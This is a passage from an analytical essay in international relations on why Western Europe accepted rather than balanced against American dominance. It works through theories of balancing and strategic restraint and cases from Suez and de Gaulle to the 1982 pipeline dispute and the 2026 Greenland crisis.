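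The years when the Soviet threat seemed less pressing provide one test of the common-enemy explanation. Layne argues that between 1945 and 1948 Britain tried to become a "third force" that could stand up to both superpowers. In May 1945 Orme Sargent, a senior Foreign Office official, complained that the Americans and Russians regarded Britain as a secondary power, and wrote that British policy must combat this "misconception". The bloc that Bevin described to the Cabinet in January 1948 was part of this plan. Gladwyn Jebb thought success would create a completely new balance of power. His colleague P. M. Crosthwaite warned that if the plan failed, Western Europe would be reduced to "pygmies between two giants".

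Layne calls this a clear case of leash-slipping. The intention seems clear in some of these documents, but Bevin was also relying on American money and asking for American military backing at the time. Alan Bullock, Bevin's biographer, thought Bevin had aimed to draw the Americans in all along. Later historians have mostly given the third force more weight. Bevin probably wanted independence from the United States in the long run and American help in the meantime, and saw no contradiction because he expected the help to be temporary.

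Britain dropped the idea as fear of the Soviet Union grew, as we would expect if the common enemy was keeping Western Europe close to the United States. But Britain was also discovering at about this time that it could not afford the policy, and Layne thinks the policy failed largely because Britain was too weak. The timing therefore supports the common-enemy explanation but doesn't rule out that Britain simply lacked the means to do anything else.

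Layne writes that immediately after the war, Western European leaders cared less about the balance of power abroad than about keeping Communists out of power at home, and they wanted American aid for that purpose. If he is right, the Soviet army does not fully explain why they turned to the United States. The enemy in 1947 was partly domestic, and the early American connection was closer to Schweller's bandwagoning than to Walt's balancing. Military fear became more important in 1948, after the Communist coup in Prague and the Berlin blockade.

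The argument that a strong enemy nearby makes a distant power welcome also has a limit, because it holds only while other states think the enemy is worse. Scholars who expect American dominance to last often say that the major states of Europe and Asia are too busy watching one another to combine against Washington. Layne answers that states have repeatedly put such rivalries aside when one power tried to dominate them all. Britain and Russia competed for influence in the Baltic and the Near East but fought Napoleon together. Churchill detested communism but allied with Moscow within weeks of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

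### Europe without the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Each explanation leads one to expect something different in the years that followed.

| Why Europeans had not balanced | What should have happened after 1991 |
|---|---|
| They needed help against a common enemy | NATO decays, and Europeans begin to arm or ally independently |
| The United States was too far away to threaten them | Little changes |
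| Resistance was hopeless | No open resistance, but fear of the United States and quiet efforts to catch up |
| They welcomed American leadership | Europeans keep the alliance although they could do without it |

In 1993 Waltz forecast that, without the Soviet Union as a common enemy, Germany and Japan would become great powers again, probably with nuclear weapons eventually, and other states would begin to balance against the United States. He wrote that "NATO's days are not numbered, but its years are." Layne made a similar forecast the same year.

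By 2003 very little of this had come true in Europe. Germany promised in 1990 not to acquire nuclear weapons and shrank its army over the next decade. European members of NATO cut their military spending from about 3 percent of national income in the late 1980s to about 2 percent by the end of the 1990s, the opposite of internal balancing. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies invoked Article 5 for the first time, on behalf of the United States.

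In 2006 Layne admitted that the forecasts were "obviously" wrong, and gave three reasons. Second-rank powers had incentives to side with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that made it harder for them to oppose it. It is also harder to balance against a state that already dominates than against one that is still rising. Layne still thought that the underlying theory was sound, and that China's rise might gradually be confirming it.

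Waltz argued in his defence that balance-of-power theory can be used to predict that balances will form, but not how soon. This defence has some merit, since theories of earthquakes have the same limitation and are still useful. But a forecast with no date is very hard to refute, and Waltz had predicted that NATO's remaining life would be measured in years. China's later military build-up also supports his general theory more than his forecast about Europe.

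The years after 1991 only partly test the common-enemy explanation, although NATO's survival seems to count against it. Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and Poland and the Baltic states wanted to join NATO mainly because they feared that Russia would recover. The wars in Yugoslavia gave the alliance new work, and its staff and shared habits may also have kept it going after its original purpose had weakened. The United States also cut its forces in Europe from over 300,000 troops to about 100,000 during the 1990s, which gave Europeans less to resent.

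### Whether the American lead was too great

William Wohlforth, an American political scientist, had a simpler explanation for why other states did not balance against the United States. In a passage that Layne quotes, he argues that balancing becomes too burdensome to attempt beyond a certain "threshold concentration of power". On this view, Waltz's theory may hold when the leading state is slightly ahead of the others but not when it is far ahead.

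Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the leading state has a strength of 50 and five others have 12 each. Together the five have 60, enough to outweigh the leader, but if one stays out the rest have only 48. The first to start arming also faces a state four times as strong, which may punish it before the others join. If the leader's strength is instead 70, all five together are too weak and there is no point in trying. The others may therefore fail to balance because they don't coordinate, as in the first case, or because they are too weak, as in the second.

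Western Europe after 1991 was closer to the first case. In 2003 the fifteen countries of the European Union had more people than the United States and a combined economy about as large. They chose to spend less than half as much on their armed forces. They could have closed much of the gap within a couple of decades if their governments had agreed to, but Britain, for one, did not want to.

The explanation works even less well for the early Cold War, when the American lead over Western Europe was greatest. According to Layne, a coalition usually needs one strong member that can attract the others and shield them from reprisals. The Soviet Union could have played this role after 1945. It would gladly have led a European coalition against the United States, and that coalition would have been formidable. Western Europeans declined because they feared the Soviet Union more than the United States.

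Europeans were willing to annoy the United States, as they showed over the Iraq war in 2003. One would expect them to have been more careful if fear had kept them from resisting it.

### The defence plans of the European Union

Layne thinks that scholars missed much of Europe's balancing because they were looking for armies and alliances meant to resist an American attack. In 1999 the European Union agreed on a common security and defence policy and planned a force of 60,000 soldiers. Some European leaders described it as the beginning of an army with its own headquarters and planning staff, separate from NATO. William Cohen, the American secretary of defense, warned that an independent European capability would make NATO a "relic of the past". Layne considers the European plan leash-slipping, and takes the American reaction as proof that American officials saw it the same way.

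The European Union's defence policy was probably motivated both by fear that the United States would push Europe around and by fear that it would not turn up in the next crisis. Either fear would lead a government to want the same soldiers and transport planes, so acquiring them is not clear evidence of either motive. Layne notes that the policy grew out of an earlier scheme to make Europeans carry more of NATO's burden, which the United States had long wanted. The Europeans had also just watched the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo, where they could do little without American aircraft. France talked more about independence, and Britain more about keeping the Americans interested.

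Layne is right that a failed attempt at balancing is still an attempt, but this one was small. The European Union never assembled the planned force as a standing army, and in 2004 it turned to battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers each. Governments seriously worried about American domination would presumably have spent more.

### Iraq and soft balancing

Early in 2003 the United States and Britain sought a Security Council resolution to authorise an invasion of Iraq. France threatened to veto it, with German and Russian support, and the United States and Britain dropped the resolution and invaded without it. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. In 2005 the political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul cited this opposition as soft balancing, arguing that states which could not stop the United States by force were using other means to make its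 policies harder to carry out. Pape thought this could turn into traditional balancing if the United States continued to act so aggressively.

Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that this was ordinary diplomatic friction. They thought the major powers could have balanced against the United States but had no reason to, because its hostility was aimed at terrorist groups and at states such as Iraq and Iran. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued that analysts should rule out everyday motives before calling a policy balancing. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, had promised to oppose the war during a close election campaign in 2002, and most German voters agreed with him, which is enough to explain why he kept the promise.

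European opponents of the Iraq invasion seem to have been trying to stop one war rather than to reduce American power. Germany opposed the invasion but let the Americans use their German bases and fly through German airspace during the fighting. German and French soldiers were serving alongside Americans in Afghanistan at the time. Several other European governments, including Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland, publicly backed Washington.

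Stronger evidence of balancing comes from the French president, Jacques Chirac. As the invasion was ending, France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg met to plan a European military headquarters. According to Layne, Chirac said the purpose was to begin building a pole of power that could balance the United States. This is about as direct a statement of a balancing motive as a politician is likely to make. But these were only four of the Union's fifteen members, and the larger European army did not follow.

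Washington retaliated a little, for example by excluding French and German companies from the main contracts for rebuilding Iraq, but it did not threaten either country's security. Both governments had defied the most powerful state in the world over a war it considered vital, and they seem to have judged correctly that they could do so safely.

### Which explanations survive

Hopeless odds were not the main reason Western Europe did not ally against the United States. Western Europeans could have turned to a powerful alternative ally, the Soviet Union, in the 1940s, and they could afford their own defence by the 1990s. In between, they feared an American withdrawal more than a continued American presence. The size of the American lead may still have discouraged some governments from spending on a rival force that others would probably not join.

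The common enemy best explains the alliance between 1948 and 1991. It explains why Western Europe sided with the stronger superpower and wanted American soldiers close by. But it cannot be the only reason Western Europeans did not ally against the United States, because they still did not do so in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russia was too weak to worry most of them.

It is hard to tell whether a country welcomed American leadership or merely saw no danger in it, because in either case it would stay in NATO and keep its army small. Europeans might have seen no danger because the United States was far away and because of how it behaved. Relying on American protection also saved them from paying for their own. Opinion polls and diplomatic requests are better evidence of welcome than the lack of a hostile coalition, which shows only that Europeans did not think the United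 States dangerous enough to be worth opposing.

Western Europe is therefore an imperfect exception to the rule that would-be dominators provoke resistance, because for most of the period its governments were resisting one, the Soviet Union, with American help.

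## How a dominant state reassures weaker ones

Each time Western European governments invited American power in, they became more vulnerable to American pressure. By 1951 they had American troops on their soil and an American general over their armies, and several of them depended on American money. They had to trust the United States not to abuse this position or abandon it. The political scientist John Ikenberry explains this trust by "strategic restraint", in which a strong state accepts limits on its own power so that weaker states will cooperate with it.

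### The winner's choice after a great war

A state that wins a major war suddenly has far more power than its neighbours, at a time when the old rules between states have broken down. Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that such a state has three options. It can dominate the others by using its strength to win every dispute, it can abandon them and go home, or it can try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order that they accept.

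Weaker states fear that a stronger one will dominate or abandon them, so if it wants their cooperation, it has to persuade them that it will do neither. It offers to work within agreed rules and to give them a say in its decisions. In return, they cooperate willingly and don't arm or ally against it.

Ikenberry compares this to the way constitutions "limit the returns to power". A party that wins an election cannot use the army against the losers, tax them into ruin or make its victory permanent, so the losers can accept defeat and wait for the next election. He finds traces of this approach in the settlements after 1815 and 1919, but thinks it worked best after 1945, when the gap in strength was widest and the main states involved were democracies. One obstacle in 1815 was that Russia's promises depended on the changeable views of Tsar Alexander I.

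### Why restraint can pay

Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, gives two selfish reasons for a dominant state to accept limits. It may expect its lead to shrink and want rules that will still serve it afterwards. Accepting limits also spares it from constantly threatening or paying other states to make them obey. American officials thought about how to preserve their country's lead. Ikenberry quotes a February 1948 paper in which George Kennan noted that the United States had about half of the world's wealth but only 6.3 percent of its people. Kennan wanted a pattern of relationships that would let it "maintain this position of disparity".

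Suppose that a victorious state can expect the following benefits, in invented units, over two periods of ten years each.

| What the winner does | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts limits | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Dominates, and its lead shrinks | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Dominates, and its lead lasts | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Dominates, and its lead lasts, but coercion costs 20 a period | 40 | 40 | 80 |

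A winner whose lead is going to shrink gains 10 units in the first period by dominating but loses 25 in the second, when it is weaker and has no willing partners. Restraint is then the better policy unless the winner values a unit of later benefit at less than 0.4 of a unit now (10 divided by 25).

Ikenberry concedes that a winner has much less reason to hold back if it expects its lead to last. A state with far more powerful AI than its rivals might expect that. But domination is still not worthwhile if garrisons, threats and bribes use up enough of the gains.

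Ikenberry thinks weaker states seldom want to refuse an agreement and try for a better one once they have recovered, because a country rebuilding after a war needs help immediately. Without an agreement, it would also have to bargain on strength alone when the winner is strongest. Joining lets it spend less on guarding against domination or abandonment.

### The commitment problem

This bargain is difficult because the weaker states let the strong state in before it has to keep its promises. Suppose the strong state accepts limits but is as strong as ever in the second period. It could then get 60 by breaking its word and only 45 by keeping it. The weaker states can work this out in advance. If they do, they will refuse to cooperate, and the strong state will lose a bargain it sincerely wanted.

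Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The winner can solve it by ensuring that breaking its word would lose it more than the 15 units it would gain. Ikenberry and the political scientist Daniel Deudney describe several ways to do this.

### Institutions that are costly to leave

Ikenberry argues that international institutions become harder to replace as they get older. Founding one takes years of negotiation, officials learn how to work with it, and other organisations make plans that depend on it. He compares this to Microsoft's operating system, which kept its users partly because so much other software ran on it. NATO also became harder to replace as its members came to share headquarters, war plans and ammunition standards.

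A strong state that wants to leave such an institution has to pay for a substitute and overcome opposition from the officers, exporters and bankers at home who benefit from membership. These obstacles are real, but sometimes too weak to hold the state to its commitments. Under the monetary system the Allies designed at Bretton Woods in 1944, foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold at a fixed price. In August 1971 President Richard Nixon ended this right without consulting them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which supervised the system, survived, but the United States had dropped the promise that most restricted its policy.

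### Mutual binding

States can also tie themselves to one another, so that each gives up some freedom and gains some control over the rest. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, call this "co-binding" and treat it as an alternative to balancing. A country that fears its neighbour can join it in a common institution instead of arming against it. The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951, put French and German heavy industry under a single authority, partly to make another war between them impractical. NATO did something similar for armies. Its first secretary general, Lord Ismay, is supposed to have said that its purpose was to keep the Russians out, the Americans in and the Germans down.

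NATO bound West Germany more tightly than it bound the United States. West Germany put its combat forces under NATO command and promised in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States kept its long-range atomic bombers under national command and could have brought its troops home at any time. If it had, it would have lost its influence over West German rearmament and the bases from which it watched the Soviet army. Mutual binding therefore restrained the United States only as long as it valued its influence over the other members.

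British and French leaders did not trust a purely European organisation to contain a recovered Germany without American power to back it up. This counts somewhat against Ikenberry, because it suggests they thought institutions could bind a strong state only if a stronger one enforced the rules.

### Allies inside American politics

Deudney and Ikenberry use "penetrated hegemony" to mean dominance by a state whose politics are open to its allies. American policy passes through Congress, several government departments and the press, so foreign governments and companies have many chances to argue their case, and they get some warning of decisions. Deudney and Ikenberry borrow Lundestad's phrase "empire by invitation" for American hegemony, but they attribute its acceptance to this continuing access and not just to the original invitation.

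In an open political system, foreigners can lobby the government and find domestic allies. Japanese companies lobbied heavily in Washington over trade. In 1993 the Clinton administration began pressing Japan to accept numerical targets for its imports, and later threatened sanctions over cars. Ikenberry points out that Japan largely held out, with support from the European Union, even though its economy was in a slump and it still depended on American protection. American dealers in Japanese luxury cars also fought the sanctions, since they stood to lose their business.

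Washington cannot easily take this access away, because foreigners mostly use the same channels as American citizens, and closing them would change how the United States is governed. But access does not give allies a vote, and it helps them little when a president decides in secret. In July 1971, the Japanese government learned of Nixon's planned visit to China only shortly before he announced it on television.

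### Protection and markets

*Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) describes two bargains between the United States and its allies. In the first, the allies gave diplomatic, economic and logistical support in return for protection and access to American markets and technology. In the second, they accepted American leadership, and in exchange the United States bound itself to rules and consultation. A later chapter, *Crisis of the Old Order*, calls security and open markets "services" and argues that they made American leadership acceptable.

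Governments can value these services without trusting the United States very far. But no rule prevents a strong state from withdrawing a service. It is held back only by what it would lose by doing so, such as bases, allied soldiers and export customers. This makes services an odd form of reassurance, because an ally that relies on one gives its provider more leverage.

### The realist objection

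Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, doubt that institutions can restrain a powerful state. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praises Ikenberry's book but rejects its central idea on these grounds. Schweller argues that an institution that is a tool of the strong state can bind only weak states, while one that is independent of the strong state cannot bind the strong state.

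In the two-period example, if the winner would lose 20 units by breaking an institution, it will keep its word when it could gain 15 units by doing otherwise, but not when it could gain 100. Weaker states most need protection in the second case. Schweller's examples include Suez, Nixon's opening to China and Kennedy's decision to plan for a longer conventional war in Europe, which several allies opposed. He thinks Western Europeans trusted the United States because it had little history of conquest and no designs on them. On this view, the institutions lasted because the members already trusted one another.

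In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters with Nau and Schweller, Robert Jervis agreed that an institution will not stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. But he thought that by then it may already have influenced what those leaders want and what they can do. For example, West Germany had no nuclear weapons partly because NATO met its needs for security and status in other ways. A later German government that wanted to act alone would lack the means. Institutions also create habits of cooperation and domestic groups that defend them, and may keep relations from deteriorating into crisis.

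Jervis's argument is convincing for Germany, but he admitted that the size and insularity of the United States allowed it to resist much of the institutions' influence. That is a large concession, since the United States was the state that most needed restraining. Schweller objected that the argument was very hard to disprove, because Jervis could always say that states would have behaved worse without the institutions. As a test, Schweller proposed that if institutions change what states want, members should break the rules less often over time, even when the leading state is in decline. Recent American coercion of allies does not support Jervis's argument.

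Events in Hungary support part of Schweller's case. In 1955 the Soviet Union and its satellites signed the Warsaw Pact, promising to respect one another's independence and not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. On 4 November 1956 Soviet forces attacked Budapest to remove a government that had just announced it was leaving the pact. The promise was at least as explicit as anything in the North Atlantic Treaty, but it did not protect the Hungarians. If institutions did restrain the United States, something about the United States itself must have contributed.

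### Suez, 1956

Britain learned that same week that American restraint had limits. In July the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt so that they could seize the canal on the pretext of separating the two armies. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops began landing on 5 November. Britain and France had not told Washington, and President Dwight Eisenhower was furious, partly because he feared the invasion would push Arab countries towards the Soviet Union.

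Britain's weak point was its currency. The government had promised to keep the pound at about $2.80, so the Bank of England had to spend dollars to buy pounds whenever too many people wanted to sell. According to an IMF article (2001), Britain had a current account surplus throughout 1956 and 1957, meaning it was earning more abroad than it spent there. Its reserves fell because holders of pounds expected a devaluation and rushed to sell first. In November alone Britain lost about $280 million, which took its reserves below $2 billion.

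On 22 November Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, appealed to George Humphrey, the American treasury secretary, in a telegram reproduced in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*. He wrote that the losses had become "much worse since our interventions in Egypt". He noted that Humphrey's officials received the weekly figures for Britain's reserves, so Washington could see how well the pressure was working.

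The United States applied this pressure mainly by declining to help. It would not lend Britain dollars or support a British request to the IMF, where it had the largest vote. It also held back a plan to send Europe extra oil while the canal was blocked. Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, after Macmillan told his colleagues that it had lost £100 million in a week, roughly three times the true figure. Washington kept up the pressure until Britain announced on 3 December that its troops would leave. A week later the IMF approved about $1.3 billion for Britain. Boughton (2000), in *Northwest of Suez*, notes that Egypt, France and Israel also sought and obtained IMF money, which was highly unusual at the time. France had arranged its credit before the invasion and was less exposed than Britain, but it could not easily carry on alone.

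None of the mechanisms that Ikenberry describes protected Britain during the Suez crisis. NATO had no rule against financial pressure, and the IMF made that pressure more effective. British access to American politics did not help either. Eisenhower agreed to meet the prime minister, Anthony Eden, in Washington but changed his mind the same day. Britain had relied on American financial help since 1945, and the United States used that reliance to coerce it.

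Ikenberry's defenders could answer that the United States was making its allies follow the rules. Britain and France had gone to war without the approval of the United Nations, and its General Assembly had voted overwhelmingly for a ceasefire. Washington also demanded little beyond withdrawal from Egypt, and released the money soon after getting it. *Down But Not Out*, a thesis on Britain after the crisis, argues that neither the British nor the American government was willing to let hurt pride end the partnership. In March 1957, Eisenhower and Macmillan, who had replaced Eden, agreed in principle to station American missiles in Britain.

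American punishment therefore had limits, which must have been some comfort to other allies. But Washington set those limits itself, without any treaty or institution requiring it to. Suez supports Schweller on the narrow point that institutions cannot stop a strong state when it thinks the stakes are high.

### How Europeans changed American trade policy

European governments had more success with American plans for world trade. At the end of the war the State Department wanted to abolish import quotas and special arrangements such as imperial preference, under which Britain and the Commonwealth charged lower tariffs on one another's goods. The British and other Europeans feared that opening their markets so quickly would bring back the mass unemployment of the 1930s. The United States used its 1946 loan to Britain to push the country towards its plan, but sterling's convertibility into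 dollars soon failed.

At trade talks in Geneva in 1947, Britain refused to give up imperial preference, and the Americans settled for modest reductions. During the 1950s, European governments removed many quotas on one another's goods while keeping them on American ones, and Washington accepted this because it wanted Europe to recover. Most Western European currencies became freely convertible for trade only at the end of 1958. Ikenberry concludes that the United States moved "a great distance" from its original proposals.

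European arguments had some effect, but so did European weakness. A trading system needs partners who are willing to open their markets and can afford to, and Washington could not create such partners with threats. At Suez, it only needed Britain to stop its invasion of Egypt, and it could force that by withholding money. American restraint was most dependable when the United States wanted something that only willing allies could provide.

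### What made American restraint believable

American politicians had to answer to voters, who had shown little interest in ruling Europe. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million two years later, largely because soldiers wanted to go home and their families wanted them back. A president who wanted to control Western Europe by force would have had to ask the same voters for taxes and conscripts. Elections were less reassuring to Europeans who feared that the United States would abandon them. They remembered that after the First World War the Senate had rejected membership in the League of Nations, which President Woodrow Wilson had done much to create.

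Europeans could also follow the American debate. In early 1951 the Senate argued for about three months over Truman's plan to send four more divisions to Europe. It approved them but asked him not to send any more without the consent of Congress. Allied governments could read the speeches and judge how firm the American commitment was and how much opposition it faced, which they could not have learned from an autocrat's private promise.

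The distance between the United States and Western Europe made an American conquest seem unlikely, as balance-of-threat theory would suggest. The United States also needed its allies' bases and soldiers against the Soviet Union, and it still needed them after each quarrel ended. This gave it a reason to repair relations with Britain so quickly after Suez. *Crisis of the Old Order* accepts that the United States had somewhat less incentive to bind itself once the Soviet Union was gone.

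Elections and open debate were not enough to restrain the United States everywhere. In 1954 the CIA, with Eisenhower's approval, organised the overthrow of Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala. The United States had the same constitution that reassured Europeans, but Guatemala was close by and the United States did not need its army. The CIA also kept the operation secret, so Americans could not debate it beforehand.

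## How long the arrangement lasted and how it was resisted

Historians can date the end of American dominance in Western Europe to the 1960s, the 1970s or the present, depending on what they count as dominance. A dominant state may be much stronger than the others, get its way over their policies, or be welcomed by them, and these three conditions can begin together but end decades apart.

Strength, control and welcome each need their own evidence. Economic output and armed forces measure strength. Control is visible mainly in disputes, when an ally wants something that Washington opposes and one of them has to give way. The best evidence of welcome is whether governments and voters would choose the arrangement again if leaving would do them little harm. In 1966 the American economy was about seven times the size of France's, but the French government still sent the American troops home.

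### Lundestad's thirty years

In his 1986 article, Lundestad estimated that the American empire in Western Europe had lasted about thirty years, which would put its end in the mid-1970s. He attributed its end partly to Western Europe's recovery, which Washington had wanted. By the 1970s the American share of world output had fallen from about half to roughly a quarter. Governments that had pleaded for dollars in 1947 now held more than they wanted, and could refuse American requests without worrying about how to pay for food.

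The empire also cost more than Americans liked. American soldiers in West Germany spent dollars there, which worsened the American balance of payments, so Washington pressed Bonn to buy American weapons in return. In September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard asked President Lyndon Johnson for more time to pay. Johnson refused, and Erhard's coalition broke up the next month, partly over how to close the budget deficit. In 1971 the Senate voted 61 to 36 against a proposal from Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, to halve the American force in Europe. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how Washington had already tried and failed to pull its troops out of Western Europe in the first decade of the Cold War.

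Lundestad's other reason was that Europeans issued fewer invitations and attached more conditions to them. In 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that the Soviet build-up in Europe was upsetting the military balance, and two years later NATO agreed to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe. The allies were again inviting American power in, but they coupled the invitation with an offer to negotiate the missiles away. The Dutch and Belgians put off their final decisions, and in October 1983 hundreds of thousands of West Germans demonstrated against the plan.

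Lundestad's thirty-year estimate fits American control better than it fits European welcome, and even for control it is only approximate. Britain had defied Washington over nationalisation in the 1940s, and Washington could still end the dollar's link to gold in 1971 without consulting anyone. In the late 1970s, most Western European governments still worried more about losing American troops than about having them. Lundestad, writing in 1986, also could not have known that the Soviet Union would soon collapse and leave the United States further ahead of its rivals than before.

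*"Empire" by Integration* (1998) examines American support for European unity, an unusual policy for an empire. American officials hoped that a united Western Europe would contain Germany, stand up to the Soviet Union and need less American money. They also assumed that it would stay inside an Atlantic framework led by the United States. On trade, however, it soon acted independently. In 1962 the European Economic Community, a customs union of six countries, raised its charges on imported chicken. The Community did not back down when the United States retaliated with several duties, including a 25 percent tariff on light trucks that remained in force for decades after the dispute.

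Lundestad (2003), in *The United States and Western Europe since 1945*, described a further move towards "transatlantic drift". The common enemy had gone, Washington was acting alone more often, and the two sides kept quarrelling about places outside Europe. In the final chapter he hesitated to predict a rosy future. He died in 2023, before an American president demanded territory from a NATO ally.

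### De Gaulle's challenge

Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in France in June 1958, challenged American control more than any other Western European leader of the Cold War. He did not think a great country should leave its survival to another country's decision. Because Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American cities, he asked President John F. Kennedy in 1961 whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

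At first de Gaulle wanted a larger say in the alliance. In September 1958 he proposed that the United States, Britain and France decide together on global strategy, including the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower declined, partly because the other allies would have resented it. De Gaulle then began to pull back. In 1959 he took the French Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's command. He also refused to accept American nuclear weapons in France unless he controlled them, so the United States moved about 200 aircraft to Britain and West Germany. France tested its own atomic bomb in 1960. In January 1963 de Gaulle vetoed British membership of the European Economic Community, which he thought would bring in American influence, and turned down an American offer of Polaris missiles. From 1965 France also exchanged large amounts of its dollars for American gold.

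On 7 March 1966 de Gaulle wrote to Johnson that France meant to regain the full exercise of its sovereignty over its territory. French forces left NATO's integrated command that summer, and foreign troops and headquarters had until 1 April 1967 to leave France. Some American officials wanted to retaliate, but Johnson told them that when a man asks you to leave his house, you get your hat and go. More than 25,000 American servicemen left, and NATO moved its political headquarters from Paris to Brussels and its military headquarters to a site near Mons.

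De Gaulle gave up much less than he appeared to. France remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty, so its allies were still bound by Article 5 to help it if it was attacked, and it kept its seat on NATO's council. French troops stayed in West Germany under a separate agreement, and in 1967 French and NATO commanders worked out how they would fight together in a war. De Gaulle had also backed Kennedy firmly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Even his nuclear force relied on American equipment, because its Mirage bombers had to refuel from Boeing tankers to reach many Soviet targets.

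Washington tried to slow the French bomb by holding up licences for the powerful American computers that French weapons designers wanted, but France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 anyway. In 1966 it had also started the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. The plan went badly, and in the mid-1970s the government merged the plan's main company with one controlled by the American firm Honeywell. American troops had left France within about a year of being told to go, but ten years of subsidies did not produce a French rival to IBM.

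None of the other allies followed France out of NATO's military command in the 1960s. Greece did leave in 1974, but over the conflict in Cyprus, and it returned in 1980. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, faced a large Soviet army across its border, and relied on the Americans to hold West Berlin. When Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle in January 1963, the West German parliament added a preamble reaffirming its ties to the United States and NATO. Britain was buying Polaris missiles from the Americans. The Dutch and Belgians had already blocked a French plan for political union in 1962, partly because it might weaken NATO, and they seem to have preferred leadership by the distant United States to leadership by nearby France.

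De Gaulle could also leave safely only because the others stayed. As long as American and German divisions stood between France and the Soviet army, the United States could hardly defend West Germany without defending France too. If West Germany had also sent the Americans home, France would have been the front line. France's exit in 1966 is therefore weak evidence that Western Europe as a whole could have withdrawn its invitation as safely.

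European resistance is stronger evidence about how much control the United States had. Dobson and Marsh describe long-established European states that were "disturbingly prone" to treat the Cold War as secondary to their own interests, and France was the extreme case. American officials disliked nearly everything de Gaulle did but could not stop him. His policy was the clearest example of leash-slipping, in which a state tries to gain more freedom of action from a dominant ally. He withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command, and it did not rejoin until 2009.

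### The pipeline disputes of 1962 and 1982

West Germany was much more exposed to American pressure than France, so its disputes with Washington over Soviet energy are a harder test of how much control the United States had.

In October 1962 three West German steel companies agreed to sell the Soviet Union 163,000 tons of wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. The Kennedy administration thought the pipeline would help supply the Soviet army and let Moscow flood Western markets with cheap oil. In November it persuaded NATO's council to recommend, in secret, that members stop such exports. Adenauer's government then banned the sale, although the companies had already signed. When opponents tried to overturn the ban in parliament the following March, Christian Democrats left the chamber so that there were too few members for a valid vote. Britain declined to apply the recommendation,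 and Soviet mills learned to make the pipe themselves, so the pipeline was only delayed.

Twenty years later, West German, French, Italian and British companies had contracts to supply equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia, and Western European utilities had agreed to buy the gas. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned American companies from taking part in the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to European companies that used American technology under licence, including the makers of the turbines that would drive the gas through the pipeline.

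This time the Europeans refused. France and Britain ordered their companies to deliver, and West Germany and Italy supported theirs. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and Reagan's closest ally in Europe, told Parliament that it was wrong for one very powerful nation to prevent existing contracts from being fulfilled. Washington blacklisted several of the companies. In November Reagan dropped the ban in return for little more than joint studies of trade with the East, and the gas began to flow in 1984.

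West Germany relied on American troops in both 1962 and 1982, so military dependence alone cannot explain why it gave way the first time and held out the second. Europeans had more at stake in 1982, when unemployment was high and they strongly wanted energy from outside the Middle East. Reagan had also weakened his case by letting American farmers keep selling grain to Moscow. It probably mattered more that in 1962, a year after the Berlin Wall went up, Adenauer feared Kennedy might make a deal with Moscow without him. In 1982 hardly anyone in Bonn believed the Americans would go home over a dispute about turbines. An ally's dependence gives a protector leverage only if the ally thinks the protector might withdraw.

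### Greenland

That possibility became much easier to believe in 2025, when Donald Trump began his second term as president and wanted the United States to own Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark where it already had a military base. The United States hardly needed ownership for military purposes. Under a 1951 agreement amended in 2004, it had to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its operations there, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026). It had not always followed the rules. During the Cold War, it planned missile silos under the Greenland ice without telling the Danes, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale*.

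The dispute over Greenland became a crisis in January 2026. On 6 January the leaders of seven European countries declared that Greenland's future belonged to Greenlanders. On 14 January the foreign ministers of Denmark, Greenland and the United States met but failed to agree. The next day, according to *Europe's American Predicament* (Pierini, 2026), military personnel from Denmark and six other European countries began meeting on the island. Trump then threatened tariffs from 1 February on the seven countries whose personnel were meeting there, and on Finland, unless the United States got Greenland. He withdrew the threat at Davos after talks with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and spoke of a "future deal", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

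*Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, by the policy analysts Besch and Varma (2026), attributes his retreat to falling markets, thin support among Americans, and the European Union's threat to use its anti-coercion instrument. This 2023 law lets the Union answer economic blackmail with tariffs or with limits on foreign companies' services, investments and public contracts. A qualified majority of governments can trigger it, so no single member can block it. The Union has never used the instrument, and nobody can say how much the threat contributed. But the threat was possible because sixty years of integration, which Washington had encouraged, had given Europeans a way to retaliate together.

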